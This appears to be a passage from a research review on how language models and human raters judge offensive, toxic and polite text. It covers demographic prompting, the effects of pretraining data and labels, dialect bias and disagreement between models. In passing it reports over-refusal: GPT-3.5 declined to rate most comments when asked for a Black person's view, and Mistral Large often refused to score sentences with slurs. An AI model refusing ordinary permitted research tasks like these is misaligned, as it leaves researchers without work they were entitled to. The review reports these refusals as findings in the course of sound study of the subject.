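They did not account for the race gap either. In the first regression, the coefficient for Black raters was −0.071, which corresponds to a drop from a typical match rate of 60% to about 58.3%. In the second, the coefficient grew to −0.118, but for Gemini it shrank and was no longer significant.

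The measure of group agreement may have distorted these results. Two datasets supplied 91% of the ratings, with about 2.4 ratings per post, so a Black rater was often the only Black rater of a post. If the group's average includes the rater's own label, a lone rater agrees with it perfectly. The regression also treated every rating as independent, although 280 people gave half of them, so it probably overstates the statistical significance of its results.

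### Demographic prompting

Researchers who want a particular group's judgement can use demographic prompting, which means describing a rater in the prompt, for example as a Black woman with a college degree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested this on the DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN datasets. Nine models predicted whether each rater would find a text offensive. The prompts contained either no information about the rater, a demographic profile, or a profile with instructions to reason about how it might affect the rater's reaction.

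| Measure | No profile | Profile | Profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: mean of sensitivity and specificity | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Groups: mean squared error | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Groups: rank correlation | 0.269 | 0.295 | 0.301 |
| All raters: mean squared error | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| All raters: rank correlation | 0.434 | 0.526 | 0.543 |

Profiles barely helped the models predict individuals, but they improved predictions of group and population averages. Reasoning further improved predictions of population averages but had mixed effects on those of group averages. Wang and colleagues explain that averaging removes individual differences, as in the earlier formulas, which makes small group differences easier to see.

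Much of the improvement could arise even if profiles don't help a model predict which raters are offended. Without a profile, a model receives the same prompt for every rater of a text, so it tends to give the same answer for all of them. If 40% of raters find a text offensive and the model always answers "no", the squared error in its estimate of that share is 0.4² = 0.16. If adding profiles makes it answer "yes" for a random 30% of raters, the error falls to 0.1² = 0.01.

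The study's figures fit this explanation. When the models directly estimated what share of people would find a text offensive, their squared error was 0.065 without any profile, half the error of the best averaged yes-or-no answers. Prompts with irrelevant details, such as the zodiac signs and house numbers that Schäfer and colleagues used, would be a useful control. If these details improved the population averages as much as race and age do, the benefit would come from varying the prompts.

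Some of the signal seems to be real. When the models used reasoning, they predicted better than chance whether a group would find a particular text more or less offensive than the group's general tendency suggested. But they beat chance by less than four percentage points.

Prompting a model with a demographic profile can also move its ratings away from those of the group described. Occhipinti and colleagues compared how much a profile shifted the ratings of instruction-following models with how much the group's actual ratings differed from the average. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

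| Task and group | Actual difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, white raters | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the whole pool of raters did, yet the models gave higher offensiveness ratings when given a woman's profile. The models seem to have applied a stereotype of who takes offence. On offensiveness, profiles reduced these models' agreement with Black raters, Asian raters and women, and reduced it most with Black women. On politeness, profiles usually raised ratings that had been too low, which improved agreement whether or not the group itself rated politeness above average.

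Refusals can also make such tests harder. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid offensiveness rating for 1.3% of comments with the ordinary prompt, and for 71.1% when the prompt asked what a Black person would think.

Training on profiles doesn't solve the problem either. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education. The profiles improved predictions of how raters the model had already seen would rate new texts, although an ID number for each rater helped more. The profiles didn't improve predictions for new raters. They had helped mainly with raters who had a unique combination of traits, because the model could identify those raters from their profiles.

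### Whether small group differences matter

This evidence can be read as showing that under-representation of some groups is a small concern. Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in raters' labels for the same text, and in POPQUORN the maximum was 2.6%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was 63% to 71%. On these figures, replacing a rater with someone from the same group changes the labels nearly as much as replacing them with someone from a different group.

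The other reading is that small differences matter when they are systematic and a model applies them at scale. Group differences persist over a million posts, while differences between individual raters largely cancel out. If one group would flag 10% of posts and another 12%, a model that follows the first group leaves unflagged at least 20,000 posts per million that the second would flag.

A small share of explained variation can also hide a large difference, particularly for a small group. Suppose 30% of a pool find a comment offensive, and the 13% of raters who are Black are 20 points more likely to do so than everyone else. Race then explains only

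0.13 × 0.87 × 0.2² / (0.3 × 0.7) = 2.2%

of the variation, which is below the maximum for POPQUORN. Such a gap would matter a great deal to a moderator, so the figures from Wang and colleagues can't establish that group differences are negligible. They do show that a person's race or gender is a poor basis for guessing that person's reaction. For a moderation rule that applies to everyone, the size of the gap between groups is the more relevant figure, and existing datasets measure it badly.

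### How many raters a comparison needs

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, tested whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups of raters than others on the 350 conversations in the smaller part of DICES. The 112 raters fell into ten groups by race and gender, about 11 per group. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the raters' demographic labels 5,000 times and recalculated each group's correlation with GPT-4. All ten real correlations fell within the ranges that shuffling produced. But the ranges were wide (0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women, for example), and the researchers concluded that they needed a larger dataset to tell whether GPT-4 agreed more with any group.

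Their results allow a rough estimate of how much larger. Individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 0.107. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups' average correlations at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.107² / difference²

| Difference in average correlation | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|
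| 0.10 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 72 |
| 0.02 | 449 |

With 11 raters per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 or more. Testing many pairs of groups at once requires more raters, because some pairs will differ by chance.

A similar calculation applies to the share of ratings that a model matches exactly. Suppose a model matches 60% of ratings on average, its match rate varies between raters with a standard deviation of 11 points, and each person rates 50 texts. Detecting a three-point gap between two groups would then take about 290 raters per group. Detecting a gap of 1.7 points, which Alipour and colleagues' first regression implies for Black raters, would take about 900 per group. Only about 32 of the people who rated offensiveness in POPQUORN are Black. Having them rate more comments would help little, because detecting a three-point gap would still take about 210 raters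 per group even if each rated an unlimited number.

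## How training text and training labels change a model's judgements

Either the text or the labels a model learns from can make it agree more with some people than with others. The pretraining corpus, the large body of text a language model first learns from, shapes what the model associates with particular words and groups of people. The labelled corpus, or people's feedback for a chatbot, determines which texts count as positive.

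During pretraining, a model predicts missing or upcoming words and adjusts its internal numbers after each mistake. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. If most sentences containing "gay" in the training text are insults, the model will represent a harmless sentence containing the word more like an insult. At this stage, the model has not learned which answer to give when asked whether a text is offensive.

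Labels connect these representations to an answer. In a simple classifier built on a pretrained model, the probability of the label is

P(offensive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text, which the model learns to produce in pretraining. The weights w determine which features make a text count as offensive, so they work roughly like a definition. The constant b raises or lowers every score, so it works like a threshold. Training on labels sets w and b, and usually changes h a little too.

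The mix of texts in the labelled corpus also affects b. Suppose 5% of the texts in a corpus are offensive, and researchers add more offensive texts of the same kind until the share is 30%. The odds that a text is offensive rise from 5:95 to 30:70, a factor of 8.1. A well-calibrated model trained on the enriched corpus will give every text odds 8.1 times as high as a model trained on the original corpus would. A comment that would have had a 20% probability of being offensive now gets 67%, although no rater has changed a label.

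A clean test changes either the pretraining text or the labels and keeps everything else the same. Chatbots from two companies differ in both, so comparing them can't show which one caused a difference in their judgements.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early test of this kind. They took RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and continued its pretraining separately on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums. The four sets of text were about the same size, and the researchers had used a classifier to remove posts that looked hateful. They then trained each version on the same 76,736 posts labelled for hate speech and tested it on another 63,952.

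The political leaning of the text made little difference overall. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was between 88.3% and 88.8% for all four versions and varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points from run to run. The versions differed more when the researchers scored them separately for each target of hate.

| Target of hate | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit | Left average minus right average |
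|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 | +1.6 |
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 | +1.5 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 | +1.4 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 | +1.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 | +0.9 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 | +0.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 | +0.6 |
| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 | +0.3 |
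| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 | −0.9 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 | −0.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning versions are better at detecting hate against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ+ people, and that right-leaning versions are better at detecting hate against men and white people. The table supports the first claim well, but the second less well. Both right-leaning versions did better than their left-leaning counterparts on hate against white people, but the two news versions differed by only 0.1 points. On hate against men, the right-leaning news version did best and the right-leaning Reddit version did worst.

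The study doesn't report run-to-run variation for each target, but we can estimate it roughly from the overall score, which varies by about 0.25 points. If chance moves all ten targets' scores together, each also varies by about 0.25 points. If chance moves each score independently, the changes partly cancel in the overall score, so each target's score varies by about 0.25 × √10 = 0.8 points. Across these two estimates, the gaps for Black and LGBTQ+ people are roughly two to six times the run-to-run variation, and the gap for white people is roughly one to four times.

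Each side had only two bodies of text, so something other than politics could also explain the gaps. The right-leaning Reddit version had the lowest score on seven of the ten targets, so its text may have been less useful. On the other hand, training all four versions on the same labels probably made their answers more alike and hid part of the effect of pretraining.

Feng and colleagues also combined versions with different political leanings, which raised balanced accuracy to 90.2%. They attribute the gain to the range of perspectives. But they compared the combination only with single models, and combining several models often helps even when they were all trained on the same text.

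### Toxic text in the pretraining corpus

Developers often remove toxic text from pretraining data so that their models will produce less of it. They mostly use lists of banned websites, lists of banned words or automatic classifiers, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). However, a model that has seen less toxic text is worse at recognising it.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of two large text collections, then tested how well the models could learn to identify toxic text in three labelled datasets. Their strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of C4, a collection of web pages. Models pretrained on heavily filtered data did worst. An inverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic pages (about 8% of C4), gave the best results on every dataset.

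The smaller amount of text doesn't explain the result, since the inverse filter also removed text. A separate filter for low-quality pages removed far more text and still improved toxicity identification by about 2%.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding toxic text to a model's training data. They pretrained Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a fixed amount of C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the total. They trained two models at each level. With four labelled examples in the prompt, the models judged whether statements about minority groups were toxic, and their performance improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose.

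To see whether the models also represented toxicity more clearly, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity of each model's 384 attention heads, one head at a time. Attention heads are the components that combine information from different words. The classifiers were on average about 0.9 points more accurate for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the one trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). This interval describes variation between heads in two models, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change if the researchers trained the models again.

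The models with more 4chan text had also seen more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues checked that general knowledge barely changed when they held the total constant, but they did not report the same check for toxicity detection. The toxic text itself probably helped, because the results agree with those from the inverse filter.

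Removing toxic text can also weaken a model's prejudices. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), 3.39% of the sentences in a small pretraining corpus were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the model's measured bias significantly, and by more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. The experiment did not test judgements of toxicity. Together with the other two studies, it suggests that filtering can make a model less prejudiced but also less able to recognise prejudice.

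### The same tweets under five sets of labels

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained the same type of classifier on each of five labelled Twitter datasets. The classifiers counted words and short phrases and used no pretrained model, so everything they associated with abuse came from the labelled tweets.

The researchers ran the five classifiers on two sets of tweets, from users whose language resembled that of either mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. They call these tweets "black-aligned" and "white-aligned" because they did not know the users' race. The table adds up each classifier's categories of abuse, excluding spam.

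| Training labels | Who assigned them | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism or sexism | Researchers | 8.4% | 5.1% | 1.6 |
| Racism or sexism | Feminist and anti-racism activists | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.9 |
| Hate or offensive language | US crowd workers | 22.2% | 8.4% | 2.6 |
| Harassment | Researchers | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Hate or abuse | Crowd workers, many in Venezuela | 28.9% | 14.1% | 2.0 |

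All five classifiers flagged black-aligned tweets more often than white-aligned ones. The choice of dataset mattered even more, since the share of white-aligned tweets flagged ranged from 1.4% to 14.1%. Some of that range comes from the categories, because a classifier for sexism should flag fewer tweets than one for offensive language. Some probably comes from how the researchers collected the tweets. Most searched for abusive words, which raises the share of positive examples and makes a classifier more likely to flag a tweet.

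The racial gap is harder to interpret because nobody had labelled the test tweets, so more of the black-aligned tweets may really have been offensive by the datasets' standards. Davidson and colleagues examined two words that the classifiers nearly always treated as abusive in the dataset labelled by US crowd workers. A form of the n-word that many African Americans use casually appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. For "bitch", the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if no tweet contained both words, they would account for only about 3.3 points of the 13.8-point gap, or a quarter. Other swear words and harmless features of African American English could each explain some of the rest.

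An experiment by Sap and colleagues from the same year gives more direct evidence that raters cause some of the bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that raters were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so the difference must have come from how they read it. A classifier trained on labels from raters who weren't told the dialect learns their harsher reading.

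Biased labels can also affect later pretraining if developers filter the corpus with a classifier trained on them. The last classifier in the table would remove 28.9% of the black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of the white-aligned ones, reducing the ratio of black-aligned to white-aligned tweets by 17%. A model pretrained on the remaining text would have fewer ordinary examples of the dialect to learn that it is harmless. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies in which detoxifying the training data marginalised dialects and mentions of minority identities.

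### Labels from three groups of raters

The five Twitter datasets differ in their texts and categories as well as their raters. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, changed only the raters. They had three groups label the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group who were neither. Each group gave every comment five ratings. Two thirds of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

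The groups' overall thresholds were almost the same. The control group's odds of calling a comment more toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, so if the control group called 10% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ group would call about 10.4% toxic. The control group's threshold did not differ significantly from the African American group's. But on about 12% of comments, the average rating from either the LGBTQ or the African American group differed from the control group's by at least one point on the four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

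Goyal and colleagues then trained three copies of another small language model, BERT, each on one group's labels. They tested the copies on three existing datasets and scored them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, short test cases for hate speech | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
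| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model with LGBTQ labels did best on the first two sets and worst on the third, Civil Comments. Its low score there doesn't necessarily mean it made more mistakes, because the test labels came from general raters. A model that has learned a particular group's opinions will lose points wherever that group disagrees with the majority.

The control model scored some comments as more toxic than the model with LGBTQ labels did, and others as less toxic. It gave a toxicity score of 0.52 to a comment that supported LGBT rights and objected to the idea that gay marriage was a sin, while the model with LGBTQ labels gave it 0.12. For a comment that challenged the claim that homosexuality shows a "failure to love God", the control model gave 0.39 and the model with LGBTQ labels gave 0.73. Both comments defended gay people, so LGBTQ labels did not simply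 make the model more lenient towards such comments. These are extreme cases, because the researchers chose them from the comments on which the models disagreed most.

In a more systematic test, the researchers measured how well each model ranked toxic comments without a given identity word above harmless comments that contained it. Compared with the control labels, labels from LGBTQ raters improved the ranking for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly for "gay". Labels from African American raters improved it for "muslim" but made it worse for "gay" and "queer". Labels from one minority don't necessarily help with language about another.

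The study reports one model per group, so some of these differences could come from chance in training. Chance could also affect the labels, since each group gave only five ratings per comment. If 10% of the comments divided every group evenly, about five comments would get five "toxic" votes from one group and none from another by luck. Comparing two random control groups would show how much disagreement to expect without any effect of identity.

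### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Politeness is a good test of what happens when the instructions stay the same but the texts change. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) collected requests between Wikipedia editors and requests from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five US raters scored each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it. The researchers kept the most and least polite quarters from each source and trained a classifier to tell them apart.

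| Tested on | Trained on the same source | Trained on the other source | New human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia requests | 83.8% | 75.4% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange requests | 78.2% | 67.5% | 80.9% |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points when the training requests came from a different site than the test requests. Guessing would have scored 50%. The raters had the same task for both sites, so the drop probably comes mainly from differences in how people on the two sites make requests. The researchers left out the middle half of the requests, where all five raters rarely agreed even on whether a request was polite or impolite. Including those requests would have lowered all the scores.

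The classifier in the table used grammatical cues as well as individual words. For example, "please" tended to make a request more polite in the middle of a sentence ("Could you please...") and less polite at the start ("Please do not..."). A version that only counted words scored three to four points lower both within and across sources. The grammatical cues therefore improved accuracy but did little to close the gap between the sites.

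Collections of offensive text often differ in their definitions too. Grimminger and Klinger (2021), in *Hate Towards the Political Opponent*, trained BERT on each of three collections and tested it on all three. The first, which Davidson and colleagues had also used, was labelled by US crowd workers. The second was a 2019 set of posts, mostly from Twitter, and the third contained 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US election.

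| Trained on | Tested on | Offensive posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-worker set | Crowd-worker set | 98% | 12% | 0.98 |
| Crowd-worker set | 2019 set | 55% | 72% | 0.42 |
| Crowd-worker set | Election tweets | 75% | 93% | 0.14 |
| 2019 set | Crowd-worker set | 24% | 78% | 0.35 |
| 2019 set | 2019 set | 48% | 17% | 0.56 |
| 2019 set | Election tweets | 53% | 23% | 0.29 |
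| Election tweets | Crowd-worker set | 16% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Election tweets | 2019 set | 60% | 38% | 0.56 |
| Election tweets | Election tweets | 54% | 6% | 0.53 |

The fall from 0.98 to 0.14 is probably not real. In all four tests that pair the crowd-worker set with another collection, the model appeared to flag harmless posts more often than offensive ones. A different definition of offensiveness could make a model no better than guessing, but is unlikely to make it consistently worse. More likely, the files used opposite codes for "offensive" and "harmless". If so, the model trained on the crowd-worker set actually flagged 25% of the offensive election tweets and 7% of the harmless ones.

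The tests between the other two collections don't have this problem. On the election tweets, the model trained on the 2019 set found almost as many of the offensive tweets as the model trained on election tweets (53% and 54%), but it flagged 23% of the harmless ones, compared with 6% for the other model. Only about one election tweet in nine was offensive, so the extra false positives cut F1 from 0.53 to 0.29. F1 did not fall when the model trained on election tweets was tested on the 2019 set.

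Other detectors show similar losses. *HateBench* (2025) reports that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained only on Wikipedia comments, had an F1 of 0.74 on test comments from the same dataset and did markedly worse on other datasets.

A wider range of labelled examples may help. *PersonaHate* (2026) used artificial hate speech to train Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a very small model, separately for each of 12 target groups on which it had done badly. Training on about 2,000 examples for one group gave an average F1 of 55.6% on hate against that group, while training on the full dataset gave 79.9%. The full dataset was also larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of size.

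### Repeats on newer models

Few of these results have been properly replicated on large, recent models. The closest is the finding that toxic pretraining text helps a model recognise toxicity, which two teams reached by different methods. But both teams used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those researchers now usually use for labelling, and pretraining a large model several times would be very expensive.

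Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on left- and right-leaning text by retraining a large model. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on some of the same hate speech data, but they used prompts to give the models political roles instead of retraining them. The roles had only a modest effect on the average probability that a model gave to "hate". That average covers all ten target groups, so it would not show whether a role made a model stricter about hate against one group and more lenient about hate against another.

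*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B were more sensitive to hate against the left when the prompt gave them a left-wing role, and to hate against the right when it gave them a right-wing role. This resembles the result for pretraining, but a model can act out a political role without having learned mainly from that side's text.

The results from Debevc and colleagues also show how much training on labels can matter. When given no role, the largest Gemma and Qwen models had an average AUC of about 0.68. In the earlier study, RoBERTa was trained on the dataset's labels, without any extra political text, and had a balanced accuracy of 88.7%, which is equivalent to an AUC of 0.887 for yes-or-no answers. The comparison is rough because the newer study used a balanced sample and asked about one target group at a time, and RoBERTa may have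 learned quirks of the dataset. But AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so recalibrating the larger models' scores would not close the gap.

Evidence on African American English is also incomplete. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a small classifier, scored text in this dialect as 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six large language models and found that all of them favoured standard English when continuing text, even text written in African American English. That preference doesn't show that the models would label the dialect offensive. A direct test would be to have a current model label tweets with the same meaning in both dialects, with and without a note about the dialect.

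No one appears to have directly repeated the experiment with three groups of raters or the politeness test across two sites on a large model, either. Orlikowski and colleagues trained a single Llama 3 8B model on ratings from many kinds of people, instead of training a separate model for each group. For politeness, the loss between sites might well be smaller today, because large models have probably seen a lot of text from both Wikipedia and Stack Exchange before they receive any labels.

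## Disagreement between released models

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model, but anyone can compare how several released models label the same texts. These comparisons matter in practice because whether a post stays up can depend on which system a website uses. They are much less useful for explaining why the systems differ.

### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built sentences by combining "All" or "Some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society" and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. This produced 7,668 hateful sentences per group, or 958,500 in all. They added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences. The groups included Christians, immigrants, Boomers and anti-vaxxers, and some were referred to by slurs.

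Seven systems scored the sentences, and most have since been superseded. Two were moderation endpoints, services that developers offer only for classifying harmful text. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs. Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation endpoint, with GPT-4o at 0.569 and Mistral Large at 0.797. The table gives the averages for two of the groups.

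| System | What the score is | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation endpoint | Confidence | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.739 | not given |
| DeepSeek V3 | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | Toxicity score | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.464 | 0.588 |
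| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Confidence | 0.417 | 0.814 |

These scores are on different scales. The endpoints return their confidence that a text breaks a rule, while the chatbots rated how hateful the text was. GPT-4o's average of 0.569 corresponds to a rating of about 6 out of 10. A system can be 94% confident that a sentence is mildly hateful, so a 0.94 from one system and a 0.57 from another need not conflict.

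There were also no human ratings to show which scores were closest to people's judgements. The hateful set includes phrases such as "are too sensitive" and "don't work hard enough", so a very high average could mean that a system over-flags. The sentences are artificial, and the design produces some that hardly anyone would write, such as "Some Lutherans are diluting our heritage."

Some differences would remain after any change of scale or threshold, because the models rank sentences in a different order. On average, the Mistral endpoint scored praise of "alt-right members" higher (0.957) than hostile sentences about "woke people" (0.943), while GPT-4o scored the praise 0.000 and the hostile sentences 0.464. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that the Mistral endpoint treats the name of a hateful group as a sign of hate speech in itself.

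Systems also differed over slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." When the slur targeted Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, and the OpenAI endpoint's were between 0.018 and 0.142. People could disagree about these sentences too, depending on whether they consider a slur hateful regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Prompt wording was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a test of ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, each chatbot was very consistent across prompts (alpha above 0.9), but different chatbots still disagreed substantially. However, a chatbot with an unusually low threshold for labeling a sentence hate speech would also be consistent across prompts, so this test can't show whether the chatbots had different concepts of hate speech or only different thresholds.

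Fasching and Lelkes also estimated the score at which each chatbot started to flag sentences about each group. For Claude and GPT-4o, this threshold was close to zero for the worst slurs. Those estimates are uncertain because the two models flagged nearly every sentence containing these slurs, leaving few unflagged sentences to help locate the threshold.

### Disagreement from thresholds alone

If model A flags 10% of texts and model B flags 30%, they must disagree on at least 20% of texts, even if B flags everything that A does. The table shows how the disagreement grows as their rankings diverge.

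| | Same ranking | Similar ranking | Unrelated flags | No shared flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10% | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Only A flags | 0% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Only B flags | 20% | 22% | 27% | 30% |
| Total disagreement | 20% | 24% | 34% | 40% |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.18 |

In every column,

disagreement = difference in flag rates + 2 × share that only A flags

Two models that rank every text alike can therefore have a kappa of only 0.41. To remove the effect of different cut-offs, a researcher can adjust them until both models flag the same share of texts, say 20%. Any remaining disagreement then comes from differences in ranking. A researcher can also calculate a rank correlation between the models' scores, which needs no cut-off. However, it gives the order of the harmless texts as much weight as the order of the worst ones, so it can be low even for two models that would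 flag the same texts.

Small differences may also be noise. When Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 label the same comments twice, 2.4% of its flags changed.

Recent models differ widely in how many of Yue's news comments they flag as toxic. The table compares each model's labels with the crowd's. The crowd called 7.6% of the comments toxic.

| Labeller | Share flagged | Kappa with the crowd | Kappa at the crowd's flag rate |
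|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22.3% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27.1% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.0% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 0.43 | |

Haiku and Qwen must disagree on at least 34.7% of the 1.25 million comments, whatever their rankings. Matching the crowd's flag rate improved all three models' kappas, but they remained well below a single human rater's. (The Claude models also received a different prompt for the matched comparison, so only Qwen's improvement comes purely from the threshold.)

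The formula can make a model's ranking look better than it is when the model flags more than half of all comments, because it will then catch nearly every toxic one even if it ranks comments poorly. At its own threshold, Qwen disagreed with the crowd on about 50.6% of comments. The difference in flag rates accounts for 49.4 points of that, which leaves about 1.2 points for ranking. But at a higher threshold, where Qwen flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, they still disagreed on about 11%, compared with 14% if Qwen had placed its flags at random.

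Thresholds can also explain much of the apparent difference in quality between hate speech detectors. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the best threshold varied widely among nine detectors, but once the researchers tuned each one, eight had an F1 between 0.79 and 0.84 on the same texts. Even with similar F1 scores, these eight may have made their mistakes on different texts.

### Which criteria divide model judges

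How much models disagree also depends on the question. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to judge a chatbot's answers on six yes-or-no criteria. One set of 300 answers gave advice or decisions on matters such as credit, hiring and visas. Another 56 answers responded to requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The table shows alpha for the English answers, with raw agreement in brackets.

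| Criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the answer helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

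The judges agreed most on refusals of violent requests, which are usually easy to see in the text. On cultural sensitivity in the same set, their raw agreement was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Their 99.8% agreement on refusals in the advice set is inflated because the chatbot almost never refused, so nearly all the agreement was on "no".

Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers in the advice set unsafe, explaining that a chatbot should not give such advice. Averaged over English and five other languages, its safety ratings matched another judge's only 45% of the time. The pairwise figures imply that the other five judges agreed with one another about 93% of the time but that their kappa was only about 0.07, since they called nearly everything safe and rarely agreed on the exceptions.

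Haiku was not necessarily wrong, since it seems to have applied the prompt's definition of unsafe content more literally than the other models did. The prompt's examples of such content included "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences", and many of the answers did roughly that. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so nobody can say which reading people would have preferred.

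### Chinese and Western models on the same texts

In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese and American systems the same Chinese sentences. Some were ordinary toxic or harmless sentences, and others used new slang that looks innocent, such as "Android" for a person of low status.

| System | Developer's country | Ordinary sentences: accuracy | Toxic slang: share detected |
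|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 93.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 92.8% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 92.9% | 80.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 93.0% | 78.8% |
| Perspective API | US | 73.9% | 5.9% |
| Baidu moderation | China | 55.4% | 0.0% |

On ordinary sentences, the five language models scored within 1.4 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error for a test of 368 sentences. Their scores on slang differed widely, but the differences didn't follow country of origin, since the best and worst models were both American. GPT-4o is the oldest of the five, and its training data may not have included the newer terms. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 62% of the toxic slang by itself and 93% after the researchers trained it to look terms up online, although the training could have helped in other ways.

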